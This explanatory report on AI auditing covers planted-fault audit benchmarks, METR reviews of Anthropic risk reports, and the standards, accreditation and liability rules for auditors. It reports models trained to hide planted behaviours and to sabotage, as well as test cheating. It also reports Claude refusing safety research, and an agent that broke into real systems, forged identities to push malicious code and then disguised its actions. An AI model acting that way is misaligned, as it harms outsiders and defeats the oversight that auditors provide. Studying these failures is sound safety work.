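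The agent's main weakness was sticking to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Adding more agents doesn't guarantee success. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the right answer 75% of the time, but the agents may all miss the same things, and someone still has to pick out the right answer. Anthropic also used this hidden objective while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar fault.

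The training-data search and the tools for reading the model's internals were both key to finding the objective, and an outside auditor with black-box access could use neither.

Anthropic tested two other agents on easier or broader tasks. One received a description of a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent held hundreds of probing conversations with a model and revealed seven of ten planted behaviours. But it also produced many other suspicious conversations, and a person had to read them to find the ones that mattered.

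The 88% and the 13% measure different things, but the gap suggests that auditors are much better at testing for a fault someone has described than at finding one nobody has thought of. They will therefore probably do better when auditing a model against precise criteria than when searching a new model for anything dangerous.

### Fifty-six altered models

A test with one planted objective shows little about how well auditors would find others. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, therefore planted 14 different behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess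 to it, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each audited model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. After each one, the agent named ten behaviours the audited model might have, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Access | Success rate |
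|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many text openings for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes the first words of the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
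| Chat, plus altering the model's internals to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the second AI. When the agent had to write the text openings or first words itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used text openings in two-thirds of the runs that offered them. Some extra tools hindered the agent. Models it had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

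White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others, and even at their best they did worse than the three best black-box methods. This can be reconciled with Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need deeper access, because their argument is about what access makes possible, while AuditBench measures what one fairly weak agent did with it. The three best methods are black-box in that the auditor sees only outputs, but they need ways of prompting a model that a normal chat window doesn't offer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study by Taylor and co-authors in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

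How a fault was trained into the model affected success rates even more than the choice of tool. Some of the 56 models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, others from example conversations in which an assistant displayed it. For document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. The best method, which has the model continue a piece of text, reached 86.6%, probably because it resembles how those models were trained. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor would not know which method matched the fault.

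The results also show that an auditor can have evidence of a fault and still miss it. One planted behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that contains the expected answers. A white-box tool found signs of competitive programming inside the model, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In terms of the four probabilities, the agent's access revealed the fault, but the agent failed to recognise it.

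Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model by late 2026, so newer agents may well do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may make better use of helpful tools as they improve.

### Saboteurs that don't hide

Anthropic has also tested the auditing procedure it uses on its own models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without training them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

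This test is unusual in including sound models, so it gives some evidence about false alarms as well as missed faults. But it covered only five models. An auditor who caught only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one who wrongly flagged a third of sound models would clear both 44% of the time. The result supports only the claim that this audit would probably notice a model openly working against Anthropic.

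### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, partly because the auditors know that something is probably there and keep looking. Researchers also usually add the fault in a short burst of extra training, and Minder and co-authors, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that are easy to read. A natural fault that develops over months of training could be spread more thinly through the model.

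In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that people and AI agents had caught the planted behaviours, because these were so broad, common and easily triggered. It thought the tests did little to show whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated ones. Later results from AuditBench partly support this concern, since success fell sharply as the models became better at not confessing.

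Some natural faults are easier to find, though. The researchers trained most of the planted-fault models to keep quiet about their faults, whereas an ordinary model that cheats on a programming task may do so openly. Real auditors can also spend months on a model, while the AuditBench agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, very roughly 19,000 words. An agent that finds a real defect in the underlying Llama model gets no credit, because only the planted fault counts.

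Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, but planted-fault tests probably overstate how often auditors would find subtle, concealed faults and understate how often they would find obvious ones.

### What METR accepted, disputed and could not check

Auditors of real models can't check their findings against a known list of faults, but they work with real companies and with faults that weren't planted for a test. The fullest public record of such audits is a series of METR reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

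METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low. The reviewers read Anthropic's unredacted report, saw an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing.

One answer on that list turned out to be doubtful. Developers often look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. If training penalises bad reasoning in that text, the model may learn to stop writing it down but still reason that way. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

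Much of the effect of METR's review was of this kind and came before publication. An earlier version listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models, which matter because a large increase could bring new abilities. It wanted to compare the written answers with what staff believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

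The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. But they found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims, and were uncertain about one of them, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. Their chief concern was that the assessment might not be sensitive enough, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

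METR had some evidence for this concern, as it listed low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this misbehaviour amounts to sabotage, but if the assessment missed it, it may have missed other faults.

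The reviewers also questioned how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with better tools. According to METR, five of the 16 first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In a later review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) again doubted that staff surveys are reliable, and added that the report's argument had overlooked the risk from AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

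METR (2026) published its assessment of both the report it first received and a revised version. The revision removed two significant and six minor issues.

### An incident nobody had noticed

METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. At the time, neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January 2026.

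Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the fourth case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found these three cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR.

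The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, and the behavior is more excusable in a model that believes it is in a simulation. But it clearly illustrates the completeness problem, since METR could not weigh an incident nobody knew about. It also shows that an outside review can help even if the reviewer finds nothing, since Anthropic noticed the gap only because it was preparing to share the transcripts.

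Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### More access, less to publish

By autumn 2026, METR's access varied widely from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR expected different terms in future.

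Two weeks later METR published a much deeper examination of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low but, unlike the company, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

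Readers can't easily judge who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust a financial auditor whose working papers they never see.

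METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in October 2025, March 2026 and November 2026. The risk may really have been low, but these reviews can't show how likely METR would have been to notice a high risk, because none of them involved a model known to have been dangerous.

### What government institutes have found

Government institutes have tested models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the model often refused to help with the research, a less alarming fault. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 refused such work much less often. METR objected that the drop in refusals meant little unless its cause was known, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately.

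UK AISI's most serious finding came from a July 2026 test meant to compare two simulated computer networks. Seven models tried to break into the networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the open internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

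In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

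Nobody had been testing for deception. The institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and contained the incident within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. If the staff had recorded only whether each agent retrieved the data, they could have missed the test's most important finding.

The chance of seeing a fault also depends on the number of runs. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but the attack on the software project seems to have happened in only one. If such an attack occurs once in 43 runs on average, an evaluator who does ten runs has only about a 21% chance of seeing it. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent, which these were not entirely, because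 one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found.

It is less clear how far the model was at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task, and UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour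 as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real.

The incident also showed that testing itself can be dangerous. UK AISI said it would tighten its controls on internet access and monitor tests as they run, and it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Private auditors who test hacking ability will need similar precautions.

### Whether AI can judge safety research

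METR's reviews consist largely of judging arguments, such as deciding whether a survey of 16 people is good evidence. AI agents will need to do some of this work if they are to add to audit capacity, but so far they seem poor at a related task.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI, and the test used 92 pairs in which one proposal clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the models scored so close to 50% that chance could explain the result, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

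With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. Choosing a promising research project also differs from spotting a weak safety argument, where an auditor can often check specific claims. The results are still a reason not to leave the final judgement in an audit to a model, even one very good at searching for faults.

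### Which detection rates are known

Nobody has a reliable detection rate for natural faults in frontier models. The closest estimate comes from Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, which found three of the four serious break-ins now known, or 75%. However, the company was searching its own records for one kind of event, and the total would be higher than four if a later search by Claude missed any.

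All the measured detection rates are for faults planted in a model's behaviour. They range from 13% for a single agent looking for a well-hidden objective to 87% for the best method on the easiest AuditBench models. Anthropic's staff or fellows ran nearly all of these tests, mostly with their own tools. No comparable test has measured how often an independent audit firm finds a fault, or how often any auditor detects an undisclosed model, poorly protected weights or a falsified safety record.

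Researchers have barely measured how often auditors raise false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent always lists ten suspected behaviours. If it did the same with a sound model, all ten would be false alarms. An auditor who could report only one finding would have a lower detection rate than the published figures.

Measured detection rates vary so widely that a clean opinion could be strong evidence that a system is sound or almost no evidence. In the earlier example, 10% of systems had a serious fault and auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. If auditors detected 87% of the faults, a system that passed would have about a 1.5% chance of being faulty. If they detected 22%, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance would be about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance without an audit. Detection rates differ mainly because of how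 the fault got into the model and how well the model had learned to hide it, and a real auditor can't know either in advance.

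## What an auditing profession requires

Nobody can yet reliably tell customers how often AI auditors detect problems. People who hire doctors or accountants can't measure their error rates either, but they can rely on the standards of the profession. A mature profession has agreed criteria, a body of knowledge, entry qualifications, accredited firms, a code of conduct, liability for bad work and a supervisor that can punish it. AI auditing has early versions of the first five, but very little liability or supervision.

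*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 study by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved auditing algorithms or was closely related to it. The study drew on 152 survey responses and interviews with ten leading figures. It recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, and that someone formally evaluate, and perhaps accredit, the auditors. Since then, the field has gained its first international standard for managing AI and its first rules for those who certify companies against one.

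### Criteria and shared knowledge

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) distinguishes established criteria, which a recognised body has issued, from criteria developed for a single audit. Accountants mostly use established criteria, but AI auditors still mostly use the second kind, so they have to judge whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable before applying them. For the CV tool, the criterion "the impact ratio among applicants marked suitable is at least 0.8" is understandable but incomplete, because it ignores who reaches the first page.

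Some recent standards specify what to disclose about an evaluation, but not which results are acceptable. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes one called STREAM, which lists the information a company should share so that readers can judge how rigorous its evaluations are. So far it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

A common body of knowledge is also starting to form. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, issued guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. In its account of the network's discussions, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that evaluators report how uncertain their results are, imitate real-world use, and test in several languages, since safeguards may work differently in each. The discussions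 did not settle whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. Without one, an auditor can report that a model scored 70% on a virology test but can't say whether that is dangerous.

Auditors can find principles more easily than practical instructions. Kim and colleagues found that few existing resources cover an evaluation from start to finish in enough detail to use, so they built a prototype of their own.

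### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known established criteria for AI are in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI. The company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. A certifier examines the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year.

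The vendor of the CV tool could earn this certificate even if few women reached the first page. The certifier would check that the vendor has a procedure for assessing bias, has named someone responsible for it and has carried it out. The certifier might find the procedure inadequate if it looked only at "suitable" marks, but the standard sets no impact ratio that the tool must reach. Brown likewise argues that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model.

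Frontier developers also hold these certificates. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, a year before the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, which nobody noticed for months. The certificate covers a company's management system, not the behavior of a particular model, so the break-in does not mean the certifier made a mistake.

Certification still has some value as evidence. An auditor found the fault in the CV tool by reading the vendor's risk assessment, and a vendor without a management system might never have written one. ISO (2025) also allows a product certifier to use a 42001 certificate as part of a wider examination, which avoids repeating the management checks. The certifier would still need its own criteria for how the product behaves, and few of those exist.

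### Who checks the certifiers

The reliability of a certificate depends on the firm that issues it. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO says it adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, liability, and the technical competence of the people involved. It also has a binding annex on how much time an audit must take, and nine pages of worked examples. A rule on audit time might have helped at the Peanut Corporation's plant, where the auditor had less than a day.

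A company builds a management system, a certifier audits it against ISO/IEC 42001, and a national accreditation body assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB, the US accreditation body, lists 42006 among its requirements for certifiers on its page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. India's accreditation board, NABCB, added the same requirements to the checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The British certifier BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first to hold accreditation for 42001 from all three of the American, British and Dutch bodies.

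It is unclear how strictly accreditation bodies discipline certifiers. ANAB publishes the names of management-system certifiers, in any field, that have lost accreditation. The five withdrawals at the top of its list, all from 2026, are marked "voluntary". It lists seven suspensions from October 2022 to October 2025, six voluntary and one financial. Certifiers may have behaved well, or some may have left before ANAB could remove them. Either way, customers can find little evidence in this record that bad certification work ends a certifier's accreditation.

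All three layers concern management systems, and no equivalent chain exists for firms that examine frontier models. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm might qualify to test for cyberattack risks but not to audit a company's security.

### Personal credentials

Individuals can already choose from several qualifications, which test quite different things.

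| Credential | Who it is for | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | People who already hold a recognised audit qualification | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques |
| AI Governance Professional (IAPP) | Anyone working on AI governance | Laws, standards, and the governance of AI development and use |
| AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification (BABL AI) | People entering algorithm auditing | Risk assessment, bias testing and assurance |
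| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor (several providers) | Auditors of management systems | The requirements of 42001 and how to audit against them |

Some auditor certificates now have outside recognition. ANAB has accredited the Lead Auditor certificate from TRECCERT, which certifies professionals, under the international standard for certifying people. TRECCERT says it was the first body to achieve this for ISO/IEC 42001. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme instead certifies against ethical criteria for AI systems.

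No credential serves as a general licence to audit AI systems, and anyone can offer to do it. An American accountant, by contrast, needs a state licence to sign audits of company accounts, and getting one requires examinations and supervised experience. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "qualified" external evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what "qualified" should mean.

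A multiple-choice exam can show that someone knows what a biased sample is, but not that they would notice one in a client's data. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, half the participants found no failures in the AI they were probing, so differences in practical skill may be large. A better entry test could give candidates ten copies of a model, five of them with planted faults, and score missed faults and false alarms separately. None of the main credentials appears to include a test like this.

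### AEF-1 and the rules of conduct

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, contains the most detailed rules of conduct for people who test frontier models. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to the non-profit's *Governance* page. The forum has twelve member organisations, and METR's staff contributed to AEF-1.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. For example, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose any relevant conflicts of interest. AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their findings. In it, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

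Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that that question covers only present employment. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered "No" to the checklist question on simultaneous employment. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

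Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bans control by the developer but not by the developer's competitors. OpenAI could in principle control a firm that evaluates Anthropic, though the firm would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers would want to know about the investment.

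These criticisms apply more to the checklist than to the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could reasonably include a pending job offer. METR did disclose the job discussions, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure. But a duty that depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is relevant will work best for evaluators who are already careful. Questions about the past four years and about job offers would be easy to add to the checklist, and they would not disqualify the many evaluators who once worked for developers, since those evaluators would only have to disclose that work.

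Disclosure can do less about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A customer choosing between developers might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report. METR also called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

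In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum later asked for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. It asks that no frontier company own or govern their organisations, which would close the gap by also ruling out control by competitors. It also asks that they have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The forum wants companies to bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

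Both documents are voluntary, and the forum cannot revoke an evaluator's licence because evaluators are not licensed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that many of the forum's members share funders and have staff who came from the industry. An organisation writing rules for its own members has a reason to avoid rules that most of them would fail. Other codes are still being prepared, including one from the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors and a code of ethics from a group convened by the British government.

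### Whether accountants have already solved the problem

Some of this work may be unnecessary. Accountants already give opinions on subjects such as carbon emissions under ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts. Brown, who runs BABL AI, argues that the standard already settles most questions about how an independent AI audit should work.

ISAE 3000 identifies five roles. In an audit of the CV tool, the vendor would be the responsible party. A statistics firm that calculated the selection rates would be the measurer, and an employer that commissioned the audit would be the engaging party. The auditor would be the practitioner, and employers and applicants would be the intended users. One organisation can fill several roles, but the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party. The standard also requires suitable criteria,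 enough evidence, professional scepticism and a clear statement of whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. Firms outside accounting can use the standard if they follow rules on ethics and quality control as demanding as those for accountants.

The best evidence for Brown's argument comes from audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission based its audit rules for large platforms on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The big accounting firms could handle questions about procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few criteria for judging it and each firm had to devise its own from the text of the law. Brown argues that the standard worked but the criteria were missing, so the field should focus on developing criteria. The DSA audits support this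 conclusion, though Brown has a commercial interest in it because BABL AI sells audits under ISAE 3000 and lobbied for the Commission's approach.

The opposing argument is that AI differs too much from a company's accounts to be audited the same way. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, names three differences. The same input can produce different outputs, evaluators often can't see how a model reached an answer, and a system can act autonomously. Evaluators therefore have to test repeatedly and keep up with updates, and their method depends on the access they receive.

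The first difference creates a sample-size problem that accounting standards don't address. If an auditor runs a test 300 times without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Neither calculation shows which rate is low enough, or whether the result still holds after the system is updated. Brown accepts that auditors need new guidance here, and that few people have both assurance skills and the technical skills to test AI.

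There is also a gap in supervision. ISAE 3000 describes how to do an audit, but following it doesn't make an auditor answerable to a supervisor of AI auditors. The PCAOB oversees audits of listed companies and brokers, not opinions on AI models. EY worked under much more developed standards when it audited Wirecard.

AI auditors should probably adopt ISAE 3000's roles, levels of assurance and form of report, which customers and regulators already understand. AI auditing would still need its own technical criteria, continuous checks and supervisor. Legislators are now considering the same questions. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study, due by 1 November, of whether it could set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI.

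### Setting standards early

A second dispute is over when to set standards. Without a standard, the developer and its auditor choose the criteria for each audit, so customers can't compare the results. A careful firm also has to compete on price with one that does much less work and still calls it an audit. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria for the people in it. Even a flawed standard can help by giving critics something specific to correct. Bak-Coleman could list the questions missing from AEF-1's checklist because the forum had published it.

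A standard can lock in a poor method. Three years after enforcement began, New York City still has its median rule, which can miss a bias in who gets an interview. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, while auditors' tools can change within months. In AuditBench, the best method on one group of models gave almost no advantage on another, so a standard that required any single method would have made some audits worse. A checklist can also give auditors a reason to stop looking once they have ticked every box.

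NIST, the US standards agency, planned a general framework for its *Proposed Zero Draft*, a starting text for an international standard on testing AI. Because the field is changing so fast, it chose not to prescribe particular methods. This avoids locking in a bad method, but it also allows an auditor to comply while doing very little.

Standards can reasonably be strict now about things that change slowly, including conflicts of interest, what access the auditor had, which records to keep, and how to state confidence in a conclusion. For technical methods, a standard could let the auditor choose but require evidence that the method works, such as its detection and false-alarm rates in tests with planted faults. Someone would then have to check that evidence, which makes supervision more important.

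### The PCAOB and an equivalent for AI

The PCAOB combines three jobs that nobody yet does for frontier AI auditors. It sets standards, which take effect once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. It inspects registered firms, and a firm must register before it can audit a US-listed company. It also investigates and punishes violations.

The PCAOB's inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the files and question the audit team. The PCAOB publishes deficiencies in individual audits, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control system private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly. When the PCAOB proves a violation, it can fine the firm, bar individuals from working for registered firms or cancel the firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million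 after hundreds of staff shared answers to internal training tests over five years and the firm misled investigators.

The PCAOB has weaknesses that an AI supervisor might copy. Disciplinary hearings are normally secret, so an auditor can contest a case for years without its clients knowing. Inspections also depend on firms not knowing the plans in advance, but former PCAOB employees leaked lists of planned inspections to KPMG's US firm. In 2019 the SEC fined that firm $50 million for using the information and for cheating on training tests. The board is also exposed to politics, as the recent changes to its membership and budget showed. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate.

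Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit, so that it could adapt as quickly as the private sector, but the government would have final approval of its standards. The non-profit could hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation. Until it exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are.

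The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) favors a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, oversee them and assign them to developers. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. This is a fair reason not to have agencies run every test themselves. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, and so could a non-profit whose standards need government approval. Fixed terms, publicly stated reasons for dismissing board members and guaranteed funding would help either one resist that pressure.

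A supervisor of AI auditors would also have very few audits to inspect. Suppose it inspected one audit a year of each of the six companies in the White House pledge, and each audit had a 13% chance of a serious deficiency, the average rate at the six largest US accounting firms. Even if its inspectors missed nothing, they would find no serious deficiencies in 43% of years (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). The supervisor could therefore learn little from the annual results about whether auditors were improving.

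The supervisor could make up for this by giving each accredited firm a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, then publishing how well the firm told them apart. The supervisor could also order back-checks of real audits.

### Liability and safe harbours

Financial auditors can also face lawsuits from people who relied on their work. In the United States, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the offering documents were materially wrong, and the auditor has to show that it investigated with reasonable care. The risk of a lawsuit makes hiding a fault more expensive. Some countries limit auditors' liability so that one claim doesn't destroy a firm. For example, German law caps an auditor's liability to a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence.

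An equivalent liability rule for AI would be difficult to design, because the harm could far exceed what an auditor could pay. A non-profit with 30 staff could not pay $1 billion in damages, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Unlimited liability could drive away the most skilled auditors, or encourage the rest to qualify their opinions so heavily that nobody could use them.

Auditors and researchers also face legal risks for testing. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, and the developer could close the tester's account or sue under anti-hacking laws. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practice. The case for this is strong,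 because a tester who fears a lawsuit may avoid the tests most likely to find something serious.

Some proposals would protect the developer instead. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against certain injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. The argument is that developers would volunteer for demanding audits if passing one reduced their legal risk, and that they would know in advance what the law expected of them instead of waiting for a jury to decide after an accident.

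If both kinds of protection apply at once, victims may recover almost nothing. Suppose a certified model causes $200 million of harm. The developer escapes liability because it passed the audit. The auditor relies on its own safe harbour, or on a contract that limits its liability to its fee of $600,000. The victims recover at most $600,000, or 0.3% of their losses. The developer also has more reason to look for a lenient auditor, because passing could save it up to $200 million.

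The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so lawmakers have to settle the design soon. Courts can take many years to settle such questions, as they did for patients with PIP breast implants.

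Brundage and colleagues say safe harbours must not leave a liability gap. One way to meet this condition would be to protect auditors from lawsuits for testing a model or reporting a fault in good faith, but not for giving a careless or dishonest opinion. Damages for carelessness could be capped at an amount an insurer would cover. A developer could cite a clean audit as evidence of reasonable care unless it had withheld information from the auditor, and victims could still challenge that evidence.

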